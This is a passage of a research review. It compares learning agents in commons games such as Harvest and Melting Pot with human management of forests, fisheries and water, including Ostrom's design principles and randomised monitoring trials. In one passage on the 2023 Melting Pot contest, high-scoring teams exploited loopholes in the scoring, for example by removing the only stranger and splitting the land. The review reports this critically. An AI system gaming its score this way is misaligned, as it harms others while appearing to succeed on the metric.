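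Three novices with no rules to copy could also converge on a shared set by tentatively following possible rules and watching one another do the same. Many of these rules were silly, but they can hold as firmly as useful ones because the agents are built to be averse to breaking any rule they believe in. The agents follow rules themselves but don't punish violators, so their rules aren't norms in Vinitsky and colleagues' sense. Agents that didn't mind breaking rules would need some other reason to comply.

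### Changing the rewards instead

Researchers can also avoid the need for punishment by making agents want what is good for the group. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with a dislike of inequality. With two agents, each values a pair of expected future returns at

(0.3 × own^ρ + 0.7 × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

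where a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. They used a ρ of 0.6 in Harvest. By this formula, an agent values getting 10 points each at 10, but getting 20 while the other gets nothing at only about 2.7.

A pair of agents with preferences for both altruism and fairness earned a combined 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for agents with the inequality aversion of Hughes and colleagues. The comparison used a single random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When Wei and colleagues varied the two preferences separately, altruism accounted for most of the gain. In groups of five, fairness helped only at an extreme setting, and even then it did not prevent the decline. Fairness added little because the selfish pair already shared its harvest almost equally, and agents that deplete a map at the same speed are treating each other fairly.

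Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, which they regard as a limitation. A group of altruists has little need to punish until a selfish agent joins it.

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used an algorithm to work out the rewards. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random around a tree with 16 apples, and removed some of the apples halfway through. They scored how well the group withstood the loss in each episode, using the number of apples eaten, the number left, the inequality between agents and the time agents went without food. The algorithm then looked for a reward function that gives a higher total to the higher-scoring episode in each pair. New agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own consumption.

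The researchers tried 27 versions and chose the best on several criteria, because some others produced agents that protected the apples but hardly ate. In tests with new kinds of disruption, the chosen agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, much less often than agents with ordinary rewards, and ate more in total. With four agents and three trees, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained in the ordinary way.

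These agents show restraint mostly because of their reward function. The best version of that function used six features chosen by hand, including the number of apples remaining and how many were near each agent. The agents could also see the whole map. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' method is a practical way to design incentives when one party controls every agent's rewards. Nobody has that control over a fishery shared by rival owners, so its users would still need a way to deal with an agent that kept its old rewards.

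### People who could punish, talk or both

People punish one another without needing an extra reward function, but their punishment doesn't always help. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom, 2010) studied 165 people in 33 groups of five. In this shared-screen experiment, talking helped more than penalties. Each group started a four-minute period with 210 tokens and could collect about 665 by harvesting well.

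Some groups could send text messages before each period, some could punish during it by paying one token to take two from someone else, and others could do both. Every group played three periods with its options and three without, and the order varied between groups. Groups that began with neither option emptied the screen within about 90 seconds.

The researchers estimated how each option changed the number of tokens a group collected per period, starting from a baseline of about 298.

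| Option | Change in tokens |
|---|---|
| Can talk now | +92 |
| Can punish now | +4 (no clear effect) |
| Extra effect of having both now | +13 (no clear effect) |
| Could talk in the first three periods | +121 |
| Could punish in the first three periods | −32 |

Janssen and his colleagues suggest that punishment alone failed because its meaning was unclear. A participant who loses two tokens can't tell whether they were punished for how much they took, where they took it or how fast they were moving. Punished participants slowed down only if their group could talk, and otherwise behaved like everyone else. The marks and colours in the agents' games remove much of this ambiguity, since an agent that gets hit only when it is grey can learn to link the punishment to that colour.

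Talking also changed what people punished. Participants who could talk said they mainly punished others for breaking agreements. Those who couldn't said they punished others for things like going too fast or having too many tokens, which is close to what provokes the envious agents in Harvest. They also said fear of retaliation held them back. This fear had some basis, since targets punished back after 13% of punishments in groups that couldn't talk and 9% in groups that could.

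*Punish and Voice*, which compares punishment, messages and both together in a public-goods game, also finds that punishment increases cooperation more when people say which norm it is meant to uphold. A message can tell people the norm before anyone has broken it, whereas a learning agent usually has to break the norm to learn what it is.

Talk also had the more lasting effect. In Janssen's experiment, groups that had only been able to talk kept up their good harvests after they no longer could. Among groups that had been able to both talk and punish, only those that had used punishment collected less once they could do neither. The researchers think that punishing people weakened the agreements it was supposed to protect.

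## How human communities govern commons in the field

Communities that share a forest or a canal may have had generations to work out how to manage it, while people in a laboratory commons have an hour or two to work out how to share tokens on a screen. These communities can also hire guards, go to court and rewrite their rules. Field researchers study how well these arrangements work, but unlike experimenters using Harvest, they can rarely change one condition and keep the rest the same.

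### What field evidence can show

A case study follows one community closely. It can show how a rule works in practice, such as how irrigators find out that a neighbour has taken water out of turn, but it can't show what would have happened without the rule.

Pooled comparisons use many cases to test whether communities with a particular feature do better. They are hard to interpret because communities choose their own arrangements, often in response to the condition of the resource. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes two studies of Indian forests that reached opposite results about guards. Agrawal and Yadama (1997) found forests in better condition where communities had hired a guard for more months. Agrawal and Chhatre (2006) analysed 95 community-managed forests and found that those with guards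 tended to be in worse condition. They explained that villagers hire guards when the forest is already in poor condition.

Experiments avoid this problem by making the choice at random. In some, resource users play a game. *Evaluating the Role of Social Capital in the Sustainable Use* (2026) draws on an experiment in which Ethiopian frankincense harvesters, randomly sorted into groups of five, played 18 rounds of an extraction game. In others, researchers introduce a real institution in randomly chosen communities and then measure the actual forest or well. These trials give the best evidence about causes, though each usually tests only one institution over a short period.

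A commons also has to survive long enough for someone to study it. Suppose 100 villages each appoint a guard for their pasture, and 20 of the pastures are still in good condition a century later. A researcher who visits only those 20 will find a guard in every village and may conclude that guards save pastures, even though the other 80 villages also had guards. Studying only long-lived commons therefore overstates how often communities succeed, and it can lead researchers to credit success to features that the failed commons shared.

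### Eight design principles in an Ethiopian forest

The best-known account of why some commons last began with the study of long-lived ones. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University built a database of case studies and asked which rules worked best. According to Cox and colleagues, the long-surviving systems shared features but not specific rules. Ostrom therefore proposed eight general design principles in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*.

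Rustagi reports in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management* that livestock in Ethiopia's Bale Mountains had eaten so many young trees that the area was losing 3% of its forest a year. In 2000, the Oromia state government launched a forest programme there with German support. It divided the forest into blocks and gave 56 groups of local people the right to manage one each.

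| Principle | In the Ethiopian forest | Closest counterpart among learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Each group has its own block and must keep outsiders out | Walls and defended territories in Harvest |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits that match the work | Some groups ban grazing for two to five months a year; members who look after the forest may use its timber | Dividing a pool in proportion to contributions |
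| 3. Users help to change the rules | Groups make their own grazing rules | None |
| 4. Monitors who answer to the users | Members watch the forest themselves | Public records of zaps, and colours that reveal conduct |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Members expect anyone who damages the forest to face punishment | A second zap that costs more than the first |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle conflicts | Neighbouring groups negotiated the borders of their blocks | None |
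| 7. The state accepts the users' right to organise | Each group has formal property rights | None |
| 8. Nested bodies | The local forest administration assesses each group every five years and charges more rent where there are fewer young trees | None |

The Ethiopian programme fits some of these principles only loosely. Its border talks settled one question at the start, while the sixth principle calls for a way to settle disputes whenever they arise. The acequias of northern New Mexico, irrigation systems run by their users, fit better. Their members have long taken disputes between communities to court, and several court agreements more than 100 years old still form the basis for sharing water.

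Graduated sanctions also require penalties that fit the offense, in addition to a strong chance of punishment. A group might warn a herder about one stray cow, fine the herder the second time, and withdraw grazing rights only from someone who brings in a whole herd. This deters serious offenders without driving away people who made a small mistake.

Two forests in Nepal show why it matters whom the monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, households paid two people to watch the forest and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the forest's users did not supervise them. The municipality had also gone against local custom by banning all harvesting, even of the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected. By the end of the study, people were taking too much from the Dhulikhel forest.

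Researchers built most of the agents' counterparts to these principles into the game, such as the walls that Perolat and colleagues drew in Harvest. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents receive their record of sanctions without any effort, whereas monitoring a real forest means spending a day walking through it. Monitoring can take people little effort too, if the work is arranged well. Farmers in the acequias finish irrigating one section of land before moving to the next, so their neighbours are there to see who takes water.

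The four principles with no counterpart concern how a group makes its rules, settles arguments about them and deals with other organisations. An agent in Harvest can't complain that another shot it by mistake or propose a limit on shooting.

### Testing the principles on 77 cases

Cox and colleagues analysed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They first scored each study's support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and statistical studies 3.50, but the nine theoretical studies averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from theory rather than evidence that the principles had failed.

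The researchers then coded 77 cases. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each principle applied. They split three of the principles into two parts each, which makes eleven comparisons.

| Principle | Successes where it applied | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
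| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
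| State accepts the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested bodies | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities with each of these features did better, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but nested bodies. It was strongest for monitors who answer to the users and weaker for graduated sanctions, although punishment has received much more attention in the agent experiments.

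Including failures makes this sample more informative than one made up only of successes. But it contains only failures that someone wrote about, and the researchers left the outcome blank when an author described it as mixed. Without those mixed cases, the contrast between success and failure looks sharper than it is.

The table also shows each principle separately. If every community with graduated sanctions also had accountable monitors, and only the monitors made a difference, graduated sanctions would still look effective. Many cases also lack information. Only 36 of the 77 could be used for graduated sanctions, and only 22 for whether benefits match contributions.

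The 91 studies show little sign that researchers' admiration for Ostrom's principles biased the findings in their favor. Support for the principles was slightly higher in the 31 studies that never mentioned them than in the 60 that evaluated them openly (3.97 compared with 3.60), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some communities manage well in ways that seem to break the principles. Herders in the Sahel have overlapping territories and negotiate access as they need it. Cleaver found that villagers in western Zimbabwe preferred to spend time reaching consensus over water instead of imposing sanctions. Cox and colleagues conclude that the principles are well supported but incomplete, and that they make success more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, access to outside markets can make a community less dependent on its forest, which gives it less reason to look after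 the forest.

### Randomised trials of community monitoring

Monitoring was associated with better outcomes in the pooled cases, but communities that choose to monitor may already be better organised. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* by randomly assigning monitoring schemes to 400 communities in six countries and comparing them with 347 others.

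| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

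Local organisations trained people to check the resource, paid them for regular reports and passed the findings to residents. Everywhere except China, they also introduced the scheme at community workshops. The researchers then measured the resource itself, using data such as forest loss, the electricity used by wells, and pollutants in the water.

Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made residents more knowledgeable and more satisfied. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit's summary of the trials, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most serious.

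But monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, which the researchers measured by asking about people's norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, and the researchers attribute this to differences in existing institutions. On average, people used less of the resource without any general strengthening of the norm, so, as with the agents, a better-kept resource does not prove a stronger norm. People may have used less simply because they knew more about its condition or realised that somebody was watching.

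The trials combined monitoring of the resource with training, payments and meetings, so they can't show how much of the effect came from monitoring alone. Some of the monitored communities in Brazil and Uganda received an extra treatment, such as help with a conservation plan or text-message reminders. The schemes ran for only 12 to 15 months, with outside money, so it's an open question whether residents would keep monitoring once the payments stopped.

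Communities can also decline an institution that works elsewhere. In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities monitored in every quarter, but in Brazil far fewer did, and their number fell over time. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* finds that communities were less likely to adopt monitoring when their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating. Groundwater is also hard to see and measure. Purohit notes that the local partners had a weaker presence in Brazil and that the sensors didn't work for every community.

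People may find it easier to monitor rules they wrote themselves. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons* compared 15 possible influences on monitoring in 177 forest user groups and found that groups were most likely to organise it when they had designed the rules. This is only a correlation, but it would help explain why design principles often appear together.

### Rules need people who will enforce them

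The Ethiopian groups had similar rights but very different forests. Some had 13 young trees per hectare, while others had more than 165. In 2010, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld linked this variation to *conditional cooperators*, people who contribute more when others do. Rustagi later studied how this willingness to cooperate combines with rules.

A public-goods game, played once by anonymous pairs of members, measured their willingness to reciprocate. Each player stated how much they would contribute for every amount the other might contribute. A free-rider always answers zero, while a conditional cooperator's answers rise with the other player's contribution. Because players respond to every possible amount, their expectations of the other's generosity don't affect the measure. Rustagi calls this willingness to reciprocate *civic capital* and scores it by the correlation between the two players'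 contributions, which ranged from 0 to 0.92.

The measure of rules was the number of months in which a group banned grazing. About 46% of groups had a ban, which lasted between two and five months a year. In simplified form, the analysis then estimates

young trees = *a* + *bC* + *cR* + *dCR*,

where *C* is the group's civic capital and *R* is the length of its ban. One more month of ban changes the number of trees by *c* + *dC*, so the effect of a rule depends on who has to live by it. With invented values of −4 for *c* and 20 for *d*, an extra month would cost a group with civic capital of 0.1 two trees per hectare, but gain a group with 0.6 eight trees.

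The results followed this pattern. Civic capital alone had no significant effect, and grazing rules on their own had a mostly negative one. But a rise of one standard deviation in the term combining the two went with 24 more young trees per hectare, compared with an average of 67. The relationship still held when officials counted the trees again about seven years later.

Rustagi suggests that rules without enforcement may cause frustration, or that free-riders may punish cooperators. Conditional cooperators in groups with grazing rules spent twice as much time monitoring as those in groups without such rules. They also expected almost everyone who damaged the forest to face punishment. Conditional cooperators therefore seem willing to do the work of enforcing a rule.

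Nobody randomly assigned the rules or the conditional cooperators, so another difference between groups might explain the result. Rustagi's best check uses the diet of cattle, which eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers. The combination of rules and civic capital was associated with more broadleaf trees, especially the kind cattle like most, but not with more conifers. Better soil or rainfall can't easily explain this pattern. The check is less useful for ruling out other causes that affect grazing, such as an energetic leader who gets people to patrol. Comparisons between neighbouring groups gave similar results, but a single programme can't show whether the same combination matters for fisheries or irrigation.

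### Recognition, nested bodies and time

Governments and donors have tried to put several of the other principles into practice. Indonesia grants communities and farmers 35-year rights to use forest land, which gives some of them the official recognition described in Ostrom's seventh principle. *No aggregate deforestation reductions from rollout of community land titles in Indonesia* compared forest loss before and after the titles took effect, in a main sample of more than 4,300 areas, and found no overall reduction so far. Recognition may protect communities that already have workable rules, but a title doesn't create them. The titles also permit limited logging in some areas, so they were not certain to reduce deforestation.

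Local rules may also need outside support. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, found that community management of a fishery was less robust without links to other levels of government. This is a practical reason for Ostrom's eighth principle. Fishers can agree to leave a reef alone, but they may be unable to stop boats from elsewhere without a larger authority's backing.

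Early success may not last, either. Ota, Ota and colleagues (2023) raise this concern about community forests in Cambodia in *Forest conservation effectiveness of community forests may decline in the future*. It is hard to tell from research on other programmes how common the problem is. A review by the evaluation organisation 3ie (2025) found that most studies of land-management programmes reported short-term environmental outcomes, such as investment in forests or changes in land cover.

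Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Commons*, treat the eight principles as a first step. Later researchers added scores of other factors, which made their accounts more realistic but harder to compare, because studies defined and measured those factors differently. Among local influences, Agrawal and colleagues consider participation, monitoring and sanctions especially important. They warn that success can mean different things, since people's well-being may improve while their forest deteriorates. They call for more consistent measures and more careful tests of causes.

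### Do people and agents succeed for the same reasons?

People and agents may respond similarly to the same condition for unrelated reasons, so a match between their results could be a coincidence. People come to a commons with a language, institutions such as courts, and norms they learned elsewhere. Ostrom's theory starts from "norm-adopting individuals". When such people defend a boundary, they may be following an old agreement, whereas an agent in Harvest has only learned that shooting brings more apples.

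There is good evidence that people bring norms to a commons from other parts of their lives. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, studied Ethiopian markets that grew out of military camps, in places the army had chosen for defence rather than trade. People farther from these markets scored lower on seven measures of civic values and rules. Rustagi explains that livestock traders need norms because they often deal with strangers who know more about an animal than they do. People in remote areas deal repeatedly with the same partners, so they need these norms less. A forest group near a market may therefore look after its trees partly because of norms its members learned from selling cattle.

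Some of the agreement also comes from the way researchers build the agents. Rustagi's theory of enforcement assumes that people dislike earning less than free-riders, and Rustagi cites the same model by Fehr and Schmidt that Hughes and colleagues used for their envious Harvest agents. If envious agents and civic-minded villagers both punish free-riders, the agents are not independent evidence for the theory, because their designers took the motive from research on people.

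Agents without language or a past are still useful for finding out what a pattern requires. If simple learners deplete a resource more readily in large groups, then the pattern can arise without distrust between villagers or a breakdown of tradition, although people in large groups might also overuse a resource for other reasons. Cases where people succeed and agents fail are harder to learn from, because people have many advantages and any of them could explain the difference.

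Comparisons between people and agents would be more informative if both played the same game and faced the same change in conditions. Hertz, Köster and colleagues note in *Beyond the matrix* that current experiments rely on a few discrete actions and leave little room to vary the environment. But *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* (2019) used a suitable game, in which groups of four people harvested tokens on a 20-by-20 grid and regrowth depended on how many tokens were left. After three rounds, the researchers raised or lowered the growth rate. If agents played the same rounds, researchers could compare how quickly each group adjusted and how much it collected.

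Work of this kind has started only recently. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that laboratory experiments had not yet supported multi-agent reinforcement learning as a way to simulate social behaviour. They set out to model people's concern for their reputation in a public-goods game.

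Reputation could help test explanations for why people and learning agents behave differently. People may take less when others can see who harvested what. Agents without memory should hardly respond to the same change, but agents with memory and a way to retaliate might respond as people do. Adding memory, communication or a vote on the rules one at a time would show which closes the gap between agents and people. Researchers would need to state their predictions beforehand and record who gets punished and which patches people spare, because two groups can collect the same number of tokens in very different ways.

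Researchers also need to measure the villagers' existing norms, which they could do by first having them play the game that Rustagi used to identify conditional cooperators. If groups with few conditional cooperators harvested like independent learners and groups with many did not, that would be much stronger evidence than a general resemblance between people and agents.

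## Transfer to new places and new partners

A villager who learned to deal fairly in a cattle market can bring that habit to a forest, but a learning agent can draw only on its training, which often takes place on one map with the same few partners. To find out whether the agent learned restraint or something narrower, researchers have to test it on new maps or with new partners.

### Map, dynamics and partners

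A *new map* moves the patches, walls and paths but keeps the rules. An agent that learned to leave thin patches alone can do so on any map, but a memorised route won't work on a new one.

*New dynamics* change how the resource regrows. Suppose an agent has learned to always leave three apples in a patch of eight sites. Under the SocialJax regrowth rule, three is the best number to leave, and the patch regrows 0.125 apples per step. Under the 2017 rule, the patch regrows 0.25 apples per step with three left and 0.30 with five, so an agent that kept leaving three would lose about a sixth of the possible regrowth. An agent that switched to leaving five would have learned something about how the apples grow.

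Transfer to *new partners* means replacing the other agents. Restraint that depends on one neighbour's habit of shooting may disappear when that neighbour is gone. An agent that was careful among careful partners may also have no effective response to one that strips every patch.

The third test for a norm requires new maps and new partners, but not new dynamics, because changing the dynamics tests how well users understand the resource. A village that kept its closed season long after the fish had begun to breed at a different time of year would still have a norm, though an outdated one.

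### Training on one map or ten thousand

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on new maps in HarvestPatch, a six-player version of Harvest. The apples grow in separate patches, with the same regrowth probabilities as in SocialJax. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a hit from an agent's beam removes a rival for 50 steps.

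A program generated the maps, which measure 35 by 35 squares and have between 1 and 14 patches of varying size, so some maps hold far more apples than others. The researchers trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps, then tested them on 100 maps that no agent had seen. They did ten training runs for each setting. In each run, a single neural network controlled all six players, so the agents had only played with copies of themselves.

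Agents that trained on more maps did better on unseen maps but tended to do slightly worse on the training maps. The difference between the two scores, called the *generalisation gap*, shrank considerably when the number of training maps rose from 1 to 10 and was close to zero at about 1,000.

Part of this gap may come from differences in how many apples the maps provide, rather than from what the agents learned. Suppose the only training map yields 200 apples per agent, while the unseen maps average 120. An agent that plays equally well everywhere will still show a gap of 80. With 1,000 training maps, the two sets are about equally rich, so this source of the gap disappears. McKee and colleagues found that scores varied widely among agents trained on one map, which they think reflects differences in the number of apples.

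The rising score on unseen maps is better evidence, because agents from every setting faced the same 100 maps. It still doesn't show that the agents spared thin patches, since an agent can also raise its score by finding more of the apples present at the start.

### One agent among five strangers

The researchers then placed one agent in a group with five that had trained on a different number of maps. Of all the agents compared, the one that earned the most reward had trained on one map and played with five trained on 10,000, while the one that earned the least had trained on 10,000 maps and played with five trained on one. This was true both on the map that all of them had trained on and on the unseen maps.

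These results suggest that agents trained on many maps leave more apples uneaten, and that a narrowly trained agent among them takes advantage of this. When an agent trained on many maps instead has five narrowly trained partners, they eat the apples it leaves.

This explanation goes beyond the data, which record rewards but not who spared which apples. The rewards are consistent with it, though. An agent earned more if it was narrowly trained, whether its partners were broadly trained (which corresponds to greed in a social dilemma) or narrowly trained (which corresponds to fear). But on unseen maps, groups with broad training did better than groups with narrow training. Broad training therefore worked like cooperation, in that it helped the group but reduced the individual's own reward.

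Slow harvesting could produce a similar pattern. An agent that has memorised one map can head straight for the apples, while one trained on thousands of maps may have to search for them. The slower agent would leave apples for others without deliberately sparing them, like the slow-moving students in the token experiment. This explanation is less convincing for the unseen maps, where the narrowly trained agent still did best even though a memorised route shouldn't help.

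Narrowly trained agents might also shoot more, or be better at dodging. A direct test would count how often each agent took the last apple in a patch, which McKee and colleagues call an "endangered apple". If broadly trained agents took fewer of these apples when they had a clear path to them, that would show they had learned selective restraint that carries over to new maps. The mixed groups suggest that an agent with such restraint would still need some way to stop strangers from eating the apples it leaves.

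### More varied partners in training

In a separate experiment, McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four or eight different agents on a single map, with five runs for each population size. They measured variety as the chance that two agents drawn at random would choose different actions in the same situation.

Larger populations were much more varied, but in HarvestPatch, agents that had trained only with copies of themselves earned as much reward as agents from a population of eight. In the cooking game Overcooked and a version of Capture the Flag, agents from larger populations did better.

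The difference may lie in the kind of variety the agents met. Eight selfish learners can differ in whether they turn left or right and still all strip the patches. McKee and colleagues similarly note of their measure that different actions sometimes lead to identical outcomes. Varied partners did help agents learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Weis and colleagues studied, but those partners differed in how they responded to cooperation and defection.

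Variety in motives may be more useful. When the researchers gave agents different preferences about how the group should share its rewards, the population became more varied than one without such preferences. They report that such populations did better in HarvestPatch in earlier work.

### How Melting Pot introduces strangers

All the partners in HarvestPatch had learned by the same method. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test, which places agents among unfamiliar agents that researchers have trained to behave in a particular way.

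1. Agents train on a game for as long as their designers like. They know its map and rules, but never meet the strangers.
2. The researchers separately train the strangers, which they call bots. They often use extra rewards to give a bot a habit, such as shooting readily or cleaning a river only when others clean.
3. They put agents and bots together in the game and let them play without further learning. The score is the average reward of the agents under test and leaves out what the bots earn.

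The agents are *residents* when they outnumber the bots and *visitors* when the bots outnumber them. Another test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

Melting Pot keeps the map and the regrowth rule the same, so it tests only transfer to new partners. Agents can't generally move from one of its games to another, because the games can differ in what agents see and which actions they can take.

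One group of bots shows why a change of partners isn't enough to establish a norm. On the partnership map, the two agents guarding a room's entrances must trust each other not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues didn't know how to train this trust, so they penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, and each guarded one entrance and picked apples only on its own side.

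These bots keep to their own side even with new partners, and even though the penalty no longer applies. They learned to avoid a particular line, so they might well lose the habit on a map with differently shaped rooms. Someone who tested them only with new partners might wrongly conclude that they had learned a norm about sharing a room.

### The first commons scores

The first version of Melting Pot put 16 players on each of its three Harvest maps. The strangers on the open map shot readily and harvested without restraint. On the closed map, they also shot, but generally harvested with restraint if they gained control of a room.

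The table gives average rewards for agents trained with V-MPO, one of the three methods tested. Selfish agents trained on their own rewards, while group-rewarded agents trained on the average reward of all players. The last column is for agents that chose every action at random.

| Map | Partners | Selfish | Group-rewarded | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Familiar only | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
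| Open | 2 strangers join 14 residents | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Open | 6 strangers join 10 residents | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Closed | Familiar only | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed | 2 strangers join 14 residents | 96.8 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Closed | 6 strangers join 10 residents | 91.4 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Closed | 4 visitors join 12 strangers | 81.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

On the open map, group-rewarded agents earned about four times as much as selfish ones when they were among themselves. Their reward fell by 63% with two strangers present and by 80% with six. The other two learning methods produced similar drops.

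Selfish agents earned almost as much after strangers arrived as before, because their earnings were already low. Without strangers, they earned only about half as much as agents moving at random. Training had taught them to find apples efficiently, and they stripped the map, much as the 2017 agents did at their worst point.

Sixteen copies of one group-rewarded agent earned 65.9 on the open map, as much as the full set of different agents, so the agent didn't need others to specialise in different jobs, such as guarding. It seems to have done well because the other agents were careful too.

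The selfish agents did much better on the closed map, where they could guard rooms. Even when four of them visited a group of 12 aggressive strangers, they earned 82% as much as they did among themselves. Guarding transfers well because it doesn't require anyone's cooperation. Inside the room, the guard shows the same private restraint as the armed agent did in 2017.

Across all their games, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained for the collective reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than selfish agents did. In several games, the collective-reward agents had learned only to cooperate and had no defence against a defector. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents need to adjust the balance between selfishness and concern for the group to suit the situation.

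### Separating theft from violence

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and over 250 tests. It also reduced the Harvest games to seven players and changed the strangers.

On the open map, five residents meet two strangers that overharvest. In one test, the strangers are quick to shoot and good at dodging. In the other, they never shoot, because the researchers penalised them for it during training. If a group does well against the peaceful strangers but badly against the violent ones, it can probably protect its apples but can't defend itself against being shot.

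Similarly, in two tests on the closed map, peaceful strangers strip any room they enter. In the other two, strangers shoot, but harvest sustainably if they capture a room. The partnership map adds aggressive strangers that harvest sustainably but don't trust a partner.

Group-rewarded agents had the best results on the open and partnership maps, although selfish agents did better on average across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues describe the results as a rough guide to what ordinary learning methods can do, because they didn't tune each method carefully.

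### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition to train agents that cooperate with strangers. It attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many kinds of partner and in many environments.

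Teams trained agents for Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory, in which agents claim parts of a map and can permanently remove one another. Commons Harvest was not included, so the results are better evidence of how agents treat strangers than of whether they spare a resource.

Teams could develop their agents against 22 public tests. During a practice period, they also received scores on 12 of the 51 evaluation tests and could adjust their agents, but they couldn't inspect the bots. The organisers then evaluated 23 teams on all 51 tests, which used bots the teams hadn't seen, and ran each agent population for 80 episodes per test.

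Eight of the 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of using learning, including ways to recognise players from their own team, plan routes and avoid being shot. They repeatedly improved the rules after watching how they performed.

Many of the high-scoring teams left the strangers badly off. In one recorded episode of Territory, two agents from the same team removed the only stranger and then divided the land between them. This raised the team's score, which counted only its own rewards. Trivedi and colleagues report that the problem was especially severe among hand-written solutions, whose designers had found loopholes in the scoring.

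The top two teams also ranked highly because of a few games and did very badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, used more varied tests and included several measures of social welfare. A team's rank is therefore weak evidence of whether its agents would behave well towards others.

### A transferred norm or better self-defence?

A later method, *Advantage Alignment*, raised the score on the open Harvest map. It is a form of opponent shaping, which trains agents to make choices that benefit both themselves and others. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test in which five copies of an agent trained this way faced two exploitative strangers. The agents averaged a normalised reward of 1.63, well above all the baselines.

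Melting Pot's scale gives the worst agent in a comparison a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. In the first version's test with two strangers on the open map, those scores would correspond to 10.1 and 24.5 apples. On that scale, a score of 1.63 would equal about 33.6 apples, roughly half of what group-rewarded agents earned without strangers. This conversion only illustrates the size of the improvement, because the newer test has different numbers of players and different bots.

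The five agents probably need some restraint to earn that much, since they would have nothing to defend if they stripped their own patch. But we can't tell from the score how they dealt with the two strangers. A group could protect its apples by shooting a stranger only after the stranger has emptied a thin patch, or by shooting every stranger on sight. The second approach may earn more because the group doesn't wait for any damage.

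The design of the tests makes the second approach attractive. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that residents on the open map should shoot overharvesting strangers whenever those strangers come too close to a patch, which is closer to guarding a border than to punishing overuse. They also note that in one test on the partnership map, residents do better by keeping out even strangers that would harvest sustainably.

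Visitors can also score well just because of what the strangers do. On the first partnership map, selfish V-MPO agents each earned 21 apples when playing among themselves and 102 when four of them joined 12 aggressive strangers. Their own group had no norm of restraint, so bringing one with them can't explain the higher score. Perhaps the strangers kept one another out of play and left more apples for the visitors.

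Allelopathic Harvest poses a similar problem. In one test, four visitors that prefer red berries join 12 strangers that keep planting green ones. Selfish agents trained with the A3C method earned 138 points each as visitors, compared with 64 among themselves. They may have adopted the strangers' convention and helped plant green berries, or eaten berries the strangers planted.

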